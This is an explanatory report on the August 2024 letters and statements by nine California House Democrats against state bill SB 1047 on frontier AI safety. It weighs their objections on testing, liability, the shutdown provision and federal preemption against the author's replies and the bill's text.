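# Congressional Democrats' intervention against California's SB 1047

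## The bill and the five interventions of August 2024

In August 2024, nine Democratic members of the US House of Representatives from California publicly opposed SB 1047, a bill in their state's legislature. The bill, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have placed safety duties on the companies that train the largest AI models. Eight of the nine asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, and he did so on 29 September 2024. Newsom and the bill's author, state Senator Scott Wiener, were also Democrats.

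### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener, a state senator representing San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024 and revised it several times before the Legislature passed it at the end of August. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), came after all five of the members' documents. By the final version, Wiener had narrowed the enforcement provisions and moved a planned new regulator into an existing state agency, but the core duties remained.

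Those duties fell on the developer of a "covered model". Until 2027, this meant a model whose training both took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Wiener's office described such models as substantially more powerful than any then in existence, according to *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, a San Francisco Chronicle report carried by Government Technology. By that description, the bill would have applied only to future models.

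A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, training it further on additional data, would also have counted as a developer, but only if it spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. A start-up that adapted a large model for less would have had none of a developer's duties. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the computing thresholds every year, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

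The developer had to guard against "critical harm", which the bill defined narrowly. The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered damage on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. In practice, it also left out most of what people complained about in AI in 2024, such as deepfakes and biased hiring software.

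Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and tampering, build the ability to shut it down, and write a "safety and security protocol". The protocol set out how the developer would test the model for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it would use, and under what conditions it would shut the model down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of carrying out the protocol, review it every year, publish a redacted copy, and show the full version to the state Attorney General on request.

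Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or enabling a critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk remained, the company could not release the model. The company made this judgement itself and answered for it later; it needed no licence or advance official approval. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance annually. The company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a yearly statement to the Attorney General, and the company had 72 hours to report a safety incident such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine what a model does).

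The shutdown requirement became one of the most disputed parts of the bill, and opponents called it a "kill switch". In the final text, a "full shutdown" meant stopping the training of a covered model and stopping every copy that the developer controlled. That limit mattered for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and which the members called "open source" in their letters. Meta's Llama was the best-known American example. Once someone else was running a copy on their own computer, the developer no longer controlled it and had no duty to be able to turn it off. Before a shutdown, the developer also had to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rent out large computing clusters also had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

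The Attorney General could enforce the act by suing developers who violated it. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a later violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders. A suit had to rest on a breach of the developer's duties, not on harm alone. To decide whether a company had taken "reasonable care," a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of rivals building similar models.

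Two further provisions had wider support. The first, a whistleblower protection, barred developers from stopping or punishing employees who took evidence of a violation or an unreasonable risk of critical harm to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. It also covered contractors and even unpaid advisers, and required companies to set up an anonymous internal channel for complaints. The second, CalCompute, was a plan for a publicly owned cloud computing cluster. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented it as a way for start-ups, researchers and community groups to take part in large-scale AI development, which otherwise requires more hardware than they can afford. The bill only set up a consortium to design the cluster and report by 2026, and even that depended on the Legislature funding it in a later budget.

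### How a California bill becomes law

California's Legislature has two houses, a Senate of 40 members and an Assembly of 80. A bill that starts in the Senate, as SB 1047 did, goes through committees and a full vote there, then through the same stages in the Assembly. If the Assembly changes the text, the Senate must vote on the new version. By 18 June the bill had passed the Senate and was before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing (*SB 1047*, 2024). The full Assembly passed it on 28 August, and the Senate gave final approval on 29 August, two days before the session's deadline.

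The governor can then sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature by doing nothing. Newsom had until 30 September. To veto a bill, the governor returns it to the house where it began, with a message giving reasons. Newsom (2024) opened his message on SB 1047 by returning the bill to the Senate "without my signature".

Opponents who were losing in the Legislature needed to persuade only the governor, because legislators were unlikely to override a veto. The California State Senate (2024) lists each returned bill with the question of whether it shall "become a law notwithstanding the objections" of the governor. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) called this a major hurdle and said that clearing it would be unusual. The Legislature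 last overrode a governor in 1979. On the day SB 1047 passed the Assembly, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener announced 49 votes in favour, five short of the number needed for an override. CalMatters' *SB 1047* marks the bill as failed, though its last entry, from 29 September 2024, shows consideration of the veto still pending.

Members of Congress have no official say over state bills, as TechCrunch's *Nancy Pelosi criticizes California AI bill as 'ill-informed'* pointed out. They do not vote on them or sit on the committees that amend them. Congress can pass a federal law that overrides state law (this is preemption, and SB 1047 expressly gave way to it), but an individual representative who dislikes a state bill can only write to the people who will decide or issue a statement, as any other prominent citizen can. Zoe Lofgren told Wiener that she rarely gave the Legislature her views on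 state bills, and the eight members who wrote to Newsom conceded that doing so was "somewhat unusual for us".

### The nine members

Lofgren was the central figure and signed three of the five documents. She represented San Jose, in California's 18th district, and was the ranking member (the senior minority-party member) of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, which has jurisdiction over AI. She wrote to Wiener in that capacity and drew on the committee's record.

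Anna Eshoo, from the neighbouring 16th district around Palo Alto, signed two. She sat on the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and on the House task force on AI, and had earlier served on the Science Committee. Ro Khanna represented the 17th district, which includes Santa Clara and part of Fremont, and sat on the Armed Services and Oversight committees. These three districts cover much of Silicon Valley.

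Nancy Pelosi represented California's 11th district, which covers most of San Francisco, and had twice been Speaker of the House, most recently until January 2023. In 2024 she had no committee seat but was still one of the most influential Democrats in the country. She was the only one of the nine members who did not sign the letter to Newsom.

The other five appear only as signers of that letter. Three sat with Eshoo on Energy and Commerce: Scott Peters of San Diego (50th district), Tony Cárdenas of the San Fernando Valley in Los Angeles (29th) and Nanette Barragán of the Los Angeles harbour area (44th). Ami Bera of Sacramento County (6th) served on the Foreign Affairs and Intelligence committees and on the AI task force. Lou Correa of Orange County (46th) served on Judiciary and Homeland Security.

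Only Lofgren, among the letter's nine signers, belonged to the Science Committee at the time, although the Chronicle report described the signers as members. The nine were also a minority of California's House Democrats, 40 of whom had been elected in 2022.

### The five documents and what each requested

The documents appeared within thirteen days of one another, while the bill was in the Assembly.

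| Date (2024) | Document | Author | Addressee | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Lofgren letter | Lofgren, as ranking member | Scott Wiener | That the Legislature put the bill aside for further study |
| 13 August | Khanna statement | Khanna | The public (press release) | No veto request in the words quoted by the press; concern about the bill as then written |
| 15 August | Eight-member letter | Lofgren, Eshoo, Khanna, Peters, Cárdenas, Bera, Barragán, Correa | Governor Newsom | That Newsom veto the bill |
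| 16 August | Pelosi statement | Pelosi | The public (press release) | None; a declaration of opposition |
| 19 August | Rivas letter | Lofgren and Eshoo | Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas, copied to Newsom | That the Legislature not approve the bill in its amended form |

Lofgren sent her first letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) to Wiener, the bill's author, and not to the governor. She "strongly" urged the Legislature "to put this bill aside for further study and consideration". She told Wiener she had not expected the bill to move so quickly, and she credited him with good intentions.

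Khanna's press release followed six days later. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which also wrote to Newsom about the bill, cited the release as "Khanna Statement on SB 1047 and the Path Forward on Artificial Intelligence". In the passage quoted by SiliconANGLE (2024), Khanna agreed "wholeheartedly" that legislation was needed but objected to the bill "as currently written". Two days later, he signed the letter asking for a veto, although the quoted passage on its own suggests he might have accepted a better draft.

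The eight-member letter is the only one of the five documents that plainly asked the governor to act. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) names all eight signers and describes Lofgren as their leader. The request was oddly early, because on 15 August the bill was still in an Assembly committee. The members asked Newsom to veto it if it reached his desk, according to a news report reposted by iSideWith. They also sent a copy to Rivas, so the people who would vote on the bill knew that members of their own party in Washington wanted it stopped.

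Pelosi's position is the easiest to overstate, because she condemned the bill but her press release did not ask Newsom to veto it. She called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and "more harmful than helpful", and cited the concerns of Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna. Only eight members asked for a veto in writing, in a letter sent the day before her statement. At the end of August, the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported that Pelosi, Khanna and Lofgren had all urged a veto, which is correct for Khanna and Lofgren, who signed the letter. The difference may have mattered little in practice, since Newsom could hardly have mistaken what a former Speaker wanted when she condemned the bill a day after eight colleagues had asked him to veto it.

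By the time of the last letter, the Assembly committee had amended the bill and sent it on. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) acknowledged the changes but told Rivas that the bill "in its current form should not be approved by the Legislature". They attached a memo on the amendments by the Science Committee's minority staff. Lofgren had gone to the bill's author and then the governor before returning to the Legislature with this letter. She now wanted legislators to reject the bill instead of pausing it for further study, as she had requested on 7 August, though the words "in its current form" left room for another version.

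Neither she nor Eshoo rejected everything in the bill. Lofgren's letter to Wiener supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections. The letter to Rivas supported both again, though it expressed doubt about where the money for CalCompute would come from, and it also welcomed the new public reporting duties. After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote to the members who had requested it. Its president, Brad Carson, reminded them that they had highlighted the need for whistleblower protections and encouraged them to lead on the parts of the bill they had supported.

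### The veto and the members' response

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, one day before the deadline. Lofgren praised the decision the same day in a press release, House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI* (2024). She said that rules on AI risk should rest on empirical data and that the federal government should handle the issue. The release listed the letters of 15 and 19 August beneath her statement. Pelosi, who had not asked for a veto in August, publicly thanked Newsom for it.

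## The members' objections to the bill and its author's replies

Lofgren made the members' case at greatest length in her 7 August letter to Wiener, which House Science Committee Democrats posted. The eight-member letter to Newsom repeated parts of it almost word for word. Wiener (2024) replied on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He called several of her claims factually inaccurate and said her letter was the first he had heard of her concerns. He found it "somewhat puzzling" that she thought the bill had moved quickly. He had published a detailed outline in September 2023, and five committees and the full Senate had since passed the bill.

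Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, issued a second reply the week after the eight-member letter. In *Setting the Record Straight*, its vice president for political affairs, Sunny Gandhi, asked all nine members to retract their opposition and told them that 77 percent of likely California voters supported the bill.

Much of the dispute was factual, and the bill's text settles most of it, but the text kept changing. Lofgren wrote when the 3 July version was current, and the Assembly amended the bill twice more, on 19 and 22 August, before passing it.

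### Tests that did not yet exist

Under the bill, a company had to assess whether a covered model could cause a critical harm before releasing it. Lofgren objected that nobody yet knew how to do this well. She wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that developers lacked the standardised evaluations needed for a confident answer. The eight members made the same point to Newsom about methods for understanding and reducing AI risks, in a passage that Roll Call quoted. If the tests are unreliable, a company can pass them and still release a dangerous model, or fail them with a harmless one. Either way, it may later have to defend its choice of tests in court.

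The worry applied more strongly to the earlier drafts than to the final bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), reproduces a draft that required the company to identify "specific tests" sufficient to give "reasonable assurance" that its model posed no unreasonable risk. That assurance is hard to give with tests that nobody trusts. The final text required only a testing procedure that "takes reasonable care" to evaluate the risk.

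The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, had raised doubts about measurement similar to Lofgren's in a report on open-weight models published on 30 July. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes its conclusion that the capabilities of such models, and their effects on society, are difficult to extrapolate from current evidence. NTIA added that even with perfect forecasts of performance, the extra risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" to quantify.

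Wiener's main reply was that waiting for complete standards would mean never legislating. He pointed out that the largest developers had already promised to do this kind of testing, both to the White House and at an international meeting in Seoul. The bill would turn those promises into obligations. Because it referred to outside standards instead of setting its own, its requirements could improve as the field did. Gandhi also cited the White House commitments, arguing that the members could hardly call testing impossible when the leading companies had agreed to do it.

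The promises show that companies thought they could run some useful tests, but not that the tests work. The bill did not need them to work perfectly, though. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the bill, explains that "reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law and means the care that a reasonable person would have taken in a similar situation. A company with only crude tests would have had to use them sensibly. The immature science did create uncertainty, since no company could know in advance how much testing a court would consider enough.

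But Lofgren also wrote, incorrectly, that the bill "requires firms to adhere to voluntary guidance" from industry and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards. She added that this guidance did not exist. Under the final text, a developer "shall consider" industry best practices and guidance from NIST and other standard-setting bodies. A company that read the guidance but departed from it for a good reason would have met this duty.

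Her description fits an earlier version of the bill. Until an Assembly committee amended it in June, the bill required developers to "implement all covered guidance", which it defined as guidance from NIST and a planned state regulator, along with industry best practices. The amendments replaced this requirement with "shall consider". The June draft and the final text both use that wording, and the version current when she wrote, dated 3 July, came between them.

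Part of her complaint is still valid. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) directed a state agency to write binding rules for the yearly audits and required those rules to be consistent with NIST's guidance. So from 2027, auditors might have treated NIST's recommendations as something closer to requirements.

Lofgren was closer to the truth about whether the guidance existed than Gandhi conceded. Gandhi told the members that NIST had released detailed recommendations in July 2024, but the document was a draft. Wiener acknowledged this when he wrote that NIST "has not yet issued final guidance".

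### Hypothetical catastrophes and present harms

Lofgren's second objection was that the bill focused on the wrong dangers. She called it "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and said it left out misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and job loss. She argued that some of these were already affecting people in California, while there was little scientific evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties.

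In the statement reproduced in Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*, Khanna said that lawmakers should start with clear labels on AI-generated products, then strengthen privacy law to make misinformation harder to target, and then use antitrust law so that people would not depend on one or two platforms.

Wiener rejected the word "existential" and wrote that the bill dealt with "severe and very tangible risks", such as an AI model that helps someone create a new pathogen or shut down an electric grid. This description fits the bill's text, since none of the critical harms it listed has to threaten humanity's survival. Still, Lofgren had some basis for associating the bill with existential risk. The Assembly committee's analysis, which favoured the bill, praised it as a framework for overseeing AI that might cause "human extinction", a phrase taken from an open letter by AI company employees.

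Wiener replied that other bills dealt with the neglected harms. Congress often combines proposals on one subject into a single package, he explained, but California's Legislature usually considers them one at a time. It had begun the session with more than 50 AI bills, and about 30 were still pending. He listed nine, including one that would make large platforms block or label deceptive election content, one that would extend the crime of "revenge porn" to deepfakes, and one that would require developers and users of automated decision tools to assess the tools' impact. None of the nine dealt with job loss or the environment, so his answer covered three of the five harms on Lofgren's list.

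Gandhi conceded that SB 1047 did not address deepfakes or misinformation, and argued for addressing both those problems and the risks the bill covered. According to a lawyer quoted by Roll Call, Newsom went on to sign 17 AI-related bills that year, on subjects including deepfakes, data transparency and labelling. The objection was therefore largely mistaken about the Legislature's priorities, and as a criticism of SB 1047 it amounted to asking one bill to cover the subjects of several.

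The members also objected that the catastrophes were hypothetical. Wiener replied that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their models. He also quoted Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected advanced models to be able to create new pathogens soon. These were expert forecasts and assessments of models' abilities, and they did not show that a model had already caused harm on this scale.

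Lofgren supported her side with a single paper. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, examined how much danger open-weight models add to what already exists. They called this the "marginal risk": if a model gives biological information that anyone can find on Wikipedia, it has added little. To measure it, they proposed six steps:

1. Identify the threat and who might carry it out.
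2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models make the threat worse.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They cited two studies in which language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for biological weapons, compared with the internet. In cybersecurity, they assessed one case, the automated search for software weaknesses, and judged the marginal risk low. They knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models. But they found the marginal risk "considerable" for sexual images of real people made without their consent, and thought good defences were hard to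 imagine.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that research was "insufficient to effectively characterize" the marginal risk, and they warned that an incomplete study is not necessarily a wrong one. Their conclusion supports a narrow reading of Lofgren's sentence about "little scientific evidence", but it does not support treating the risk as small. They also left out scenarios in which an AI system takes over, and they expected the risks to change as models improved. SB 1047 was about those later models. The Assembly committee estimated that a covered model would take roughly ten times as much computing power as any that existed in June 2024. The finding on sexual images did support Lofgren's view that deepfakes were a demonstrable harm, but open-weight models made that harm worse, and she was defending their release.

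Later evidence counts against her position. After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision* quotes the group's final report, published in June 2025, which found that the evidence of AI contributing to weapons risks from novices "has grown", even in the three months since the draft. The experts also wrote that companies' own reports revealed "concerning capability jumps across threat categories". Wiener's office chose the passage to promote his next bill, SB 53, but Newsom had convened the experts who wrote it.

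Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate for cybersecurity was preliminary and based partly on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Lofgren could fairly say in August 2024 that nobody had demonstrated these dangers, but the bill was written for future models.

### Liability for what others do with a model

Lofgren wrote that small companies, which could not afford to develop advanced AI themselves, could use it because bigger companies had released it. SB 1047 would hold the original developer liable when someone else misused a released model. She predicted that developers would therefore stop releasing open models, and that start-ups and researchers would lose what they had built on.

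The eight members added that it was unreasonable to expect developers "to completely control what end users do with their products". Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Roll Call that a developer might do all the proper safety tests and still face liability after another party modified the model for a different use. He compared this to telling people never to produce raw materials because someone might make something dangerous from them.

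Kapoor and colleagues support this objection more strongly than the one for which Lofgren cited them. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can watch for misuse and block a customer. Once it publishes the weights, it usually cannot see what people do with them, and it cannot recall the copies. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safety training. Kapoor and colleagues therefore concluded that duties covering downstream use are "intrinsically challenging, if not impossible, for open developers to meet". Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that release or promote open models, including Meta, but the technical point does not depend on their affiliations.

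Wiener did not directly answer the liability objection in his letter. He noted that he had already made several substantial changes for the open-source community and that the $100 million threshold excluded most developers. Gandhi did answer it, saying that responsibility for safety passed to any other company that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model.

That was true only if the fine-tuning also met the bill's computing threshold. It did not address the harder case of someone who wanted to strip a model's safeguards, which would take far less computing power. The Assembly committee had noticed this problem in June, observing that the behaviour of OpenAI's models begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). According to leaked figures that may be unreliable, the company had trained GPT-4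 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. Yet the original developer would have to answer for modified versions until the changes had used nearly a third of the minimum computing power for a covered model. The committee doubted whether this was possible and proposed that a state regulator update the threshold from 2027.

The final bill still gave the original developer duties concerning versions of its model made by others. Before release, the company had to take reasonable care to prevent both its model and "covered model derivatives" from causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Unlike the shutdown requirement, this duty was not limited to derivatives under the developer's control. The bill also voided any contract term, including one in a licence, that shifted the liability onto users.

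Read literally, the bill's final definition of a derivative counts a fine-tuned copy of a model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. This looks like a drafting mistake. It would not have helped a careless developer much, because the safety protocol still had to describe how the company tested for the risks of later modifications, which the bill defined to include any fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

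Lofgren nonetheless overstated the liability. A suit had to rest on a breach of the developer's own duties, so a criminal's use of the model would not have been enough to make the developer liable. The bill also covered only harm that the developer's creation or release of the model had caused or materially enabled. The section-by-section summary suggests that judges would often ask whether the wrongdoer could have done the same damage anyway. Kapoor and colleagues wanted researchers to ask a similar question about marginal risk.

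In effect, the bill required an open-weight developer to assume that someone would remove the model's safeguards and to test it in that condition. The company could publish the model unless it then posed an unreasonable risk. So Lofgren was right that the bill could have stopped some releases, but these would have been releases of models that the developer had reason to think could help cause a catastrophe. Whether that is a defect depends on how likely one thinks such models are and how much one trusts the tests. A cautious legal department might also have held back a model that was probably safe, which is the most credible version of her prediction.

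The bill would not have applied to the open models that small companies relied on in early 2024. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's whole Llama 2 series would cost about $6 million at that year's cloud prices, far below the bill's $100 million threshold.

Lofgren conceded that the dangers of open models might one day justify precautions, "but current evidence suggests otherwise". She cited NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which President Biden had ordered, and summarised its advice correctly. NTIA considered three policies: restricting the availability of model weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to respond, and simply promoting openness. It recommended the second and advised against restrictions "at this time".

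She applied the advice more broadly than NTIA did. In its fact sheet, NTIA (2024) said the advice applied to "currently available systems", whereas SB 1047 covered models beyond them. NTIA acknowledged that its report offered "relatively little insight" into future releases and wanted the government to keep the option of restricting access later. It had found too little evidence to justify a restriction, but it had not concluded that open release was safe.

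Monitoring was not a ready alternative to the bill either. NTIA warned that the federal government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks from open-weight models and respond to them. The Benton Institute's summary of the report, also titled *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, lists compulsory audits and disclosures, where appropriate, among NTIA's proposed remedies. SB 1047 would have required similar audits and incident reports. The report therefore supports Lofgren's opposition to a ban on open weights much more than her opposition to SB 1047.

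### The "kill switch"

Lofgren's fourth objection was to the shutdown requirement. She wrote that developers would have to add "kill switches" for turning off an AI system at any time, which would "decimate the ecosystems that spring up around AI models". She argued that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model if its developer "could pull the plug at any time". This fear makes most sense for open-weight models. Part of their appeal is that a company can download one, run it on its own machines and stop depending on its developer.

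Wiener replied that she had described the provision inaccurately. He said a developer had to be able to shut down a model only while the model was in the developer's possession, not after others had downloaded it. The final text confirms this by limiting the requirement to copies "controlled by a developer".

The drafts help explain why the misunderstanding lasted. A spring amendment had already exempted copies that people obtained under an open licence, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, but the California Chamber of Commerce called the exclusions unnecessarily difficult to interpret. In June, the Assembly committee rewrote the definition of shutdown so that it covered derivatives, which included unmodified copies, only if the developer controlled them. But the definition also listed "a covered model" as a separate item without repeating that limit,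 and an anxious reader could have taken that item to mean every copy.

The committee explained that it intended the developer to build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran the model, not into the model itself. It said people who downloaded a model could "rest easy" that it would contain no permanent kill switch. Lofgren's account was therefore doubtful even as a description of the June draft, and it was wrong about the bill that passed.

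The developer of a closed model would have had to keep a way to turn it off, but it already had one. A business that uses a closed model over the internet relies on a copy running on computers that the developer controls. Kapoor and colleagues noted that such developers could block access and that they regularly retired old models, which annoyed scientists trying to repeat their experiments. Entrepreneurs had still built products on closed models, so the existence of an off switch did not deter everyone. A legal duty might have made developers somewhat more likely to use the switch, but they would also have had to write down the conditions for a shutdown in a protocol and publish a redacted copy, so customers might have learned more about when they could lose the service.

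Another provision came closer to what Lofgren feared. It required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources that certain customers used "to train or operate models". A company running an open-weight model on rented machines could have fallen under this rule, but only if it used enough computing power to train a covered model. That threshold would have excluded nearly all the start-ups she had in mind.

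### Companies that might leave or withhold their models

Lofgren's last objection was economic. She saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California", and she warned that the Bay Area's prosperity depended on high technology. She cited Meta, which had recently decided not to release advanced multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) in Europe because of what she called the region's "precautionary rules". The eight-member letter repeated the warning about companies leaving.

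Wiener pointed out that companies could not escape the bill's duties by leaving California, because the duties applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever it trained its models. He added that few would abandon the world's fifth-largest economy. The bill defined a developer as a person who trains a covered model, with no condition about headquarters or place of incorporation and no explicit "doing business" test. California could still have enforced the law against an outside company on the basis of its business in the state, so a California company that reincorporated in Texas and kept selling to Californians would have had the same obligations.

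Gandhi quoted UC Berkeley professor AnnaLee Saxenian, who studies regional economies and thought that reasonable regulation with a small compliance burden would strengthen Silicon Valley's position. Wiener recalled that opponents had predicted departures before, including over the state's data privacy law, and had been wrong each time. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because SB 1047 could forbid a company to release a product, which is a heavier burden than most rules about personal data impose.

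Withholding a model was the more serious possibility, and the Meta example fits it, since Meta stayed in Europe but kept a product from Europeans. A company with a closed model could have done much the same by refusing customers in California, though it would have lost a very large market. This would have been close to impossible with an open-weight model, because people can copy and pass on weights that a company publishes anywhere. Kapoor and colleagues cited Meta's first LLaMA model, in March 2023, as proof that limits on who may have the weights are difficult to enforce. To keep such a model out of California reliably, a company would have had to not release it at all. For those models, the threat of withholding is therefore part of the objection about liability.

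Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's later AI transparency law, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. There is no evidence that it has driven any AI company out of California or led one to withhold a model there, so its first year counts against the claim that any state regulation of frontier AI would send companies away. But it is only a partial test, because SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, where SB 1047 allowed 72 hours. Wiener's office stressed that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, and the law includes neither a shutdown requirement nor a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. A company willing to publish its safety plans might still have balked at SB 1047's release ban.

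## The claim that Congress, not California, should regulate AI

Lofgren and Eshoo also objected that California was the wrong government to pass SB 1047, however well it was drafted. In their letter to Speaker Rivas on 19 August 2024, they wrote that sometimes "the federal interest is substantial" and state legislatures "should defer to the federal legislative efforts". They considered SB 1047 one of those cases.

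### Why Washington might be the better regulator

Their first reason was that AI models cross state borders. They argued that if California restricted the release of a dangerous version of an open-weight model, somebody could release it in another state and Californians could download it from there. They concluded that the bill would have "minimal effect" on people trying to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

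Lofgren and Eshoo preferred federal rules to control the physical tools that such people would need. They added that robust controls already existed for many of these threats. An advantage of this approach is that a would-be poisoner needs chemicals and equipment as well as instructions, so a check at the point of sale works no matter which AI model gave the instructions or where its developer is based.

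They also argued that only the federal government could negotiate AI rules with other countries and get them to comply. They thought the United States led China in AI but could lose that lead if regulation damaged innovation. The whole country would bear that loss, but California's legislators answer only to Californians. Lofgren and Eshoo concluded that the bill, even as amended, "would be adverse to the national interest".

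Kevin Frazier, an AI and law fellow at the University of Texas, later gave a stronger version of the argument at a September 2025 hearing, recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025). He pointed out that Anthropic does not train its models separately for each of the 50 states, so a state that regulates training regulates it for everyone. He would have let states regulate how people use AI, but not how companies develop it. This distinction explains better than anything in the Rivas letter why a member of Congress might accept a California law on AI in hiring and still object to SB 1047. Neil Richards, a law professor at the same hearing, opposed wiping out state AI laws, but he also thought the states had their clearest role in regulating the use of AI.

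### The replies

SB 1047 would also have bound out-of-state developers that sold to Californians, which weakens the point about other states. The main gap in its coverage was developers with no business in California, especially foreign ones. A federal law would also be hard to enforce against foreign developers, since Congress cannot stop a laboratory in China from posting its weights online. That is a good reason to negotiate with China, but California could have had its own law during the negotiations.

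Controls on physical tools would also not have addressed some of the critical harms the bill covered, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which don't require pathogens or uranium.

Wiener replied mostly by pointing to Congress's record. He told the journalist Garrison Lovely that he would prefer "one strong federal law", but noted that Congress had not meaningfully regulated technology in decades, apart from its ban on TikTok (Lovely, 2024, *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*). California had responded by passing its own laws on data privacy and net neutrality. Lovely added that Republicans had promised to block meaningful federal legislation on AI and to reverse President Biden's executive order, the nearest thing to national regulation at the time.

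Federal law would also have overridden SB 1047, so Congress could have replaced the bill at any time by passing a better law. Until then, companies would have had to comply with California's rules, which would have been a real drawback if those rules were bad. But Lofgren and Eshoo asked the state to defer to federal "efforts", and no federal law yet required the developers of advanced models to test them. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he still rejected the idea that California should wait for Congress.

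### Privacy, clean air and net neutrality

Lofgren and Eshoo supported letting California set its own rules in some other areas. They told Rivas that they had "acted vigorously" to protect California's privacy laws and its special position under the Clean Air Act from federal preemption, despite intense opposition from industry and some in Congress.

Clean air is easier to distinguish from AI than privacy is. The Clean Air Act lets California seek permission to set stricter vehicle standards than the rest of the country. Congress had given the state no similar role in AI, though it had not barred California from acting either. Privacy is much closer to AI, because personal data crosses state lines as easily as model weights do and the companies that collect it operate nationally. California passed privacy legislation because Congress had not, and Lofgren and Eshoo defended that legislation.

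Pelosi had gone further in 2018, when she backed another of Wiener's bills. The first Trump administration had dropped the federal net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike rather than block or slow some of it. Wiener wrote SB 822 to restore the rules in California. On 18 September 2018, while the bill awaited the governor's signature, Pelosi stood beside him in San Francisco, praised his "great leadership" and said the legislation would "lead the way in the rest of the country" (Pelosi, 2018, *Pelosi Remarks at Press Conference in Support of California Senate Bill*).

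She also called Eshoo "the queen of net neutrality". Eshoo had just organised a letter of concern about Verizon, which had slowed the Santa Clara County Fire Department's data service while the department fought the largest wildfire in California's history. The internet is at least as much an interstate business as AI is. In 2018 Pelosi saw the bill's influence on other states as a point in its favour, whereas Frazier later treated such influence as the main problem with state rules on AI development.

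In her 2024 statement, Pelosi wrote that she wanted California to lead on AI and thought SB 1047 would do more harm than good. Her position was not flatly inconsistent, because it did not depend on the claim that only Congress should act. Lofgren and Eshoo had the harder task of explaining why AI safety was different.

The congressional Democrats argued in part that the evidence was too thin for "such a restrictive law at this time". That may be right, but it is also an argument against Congress passing the same law, so it doesn't establish which government should act.

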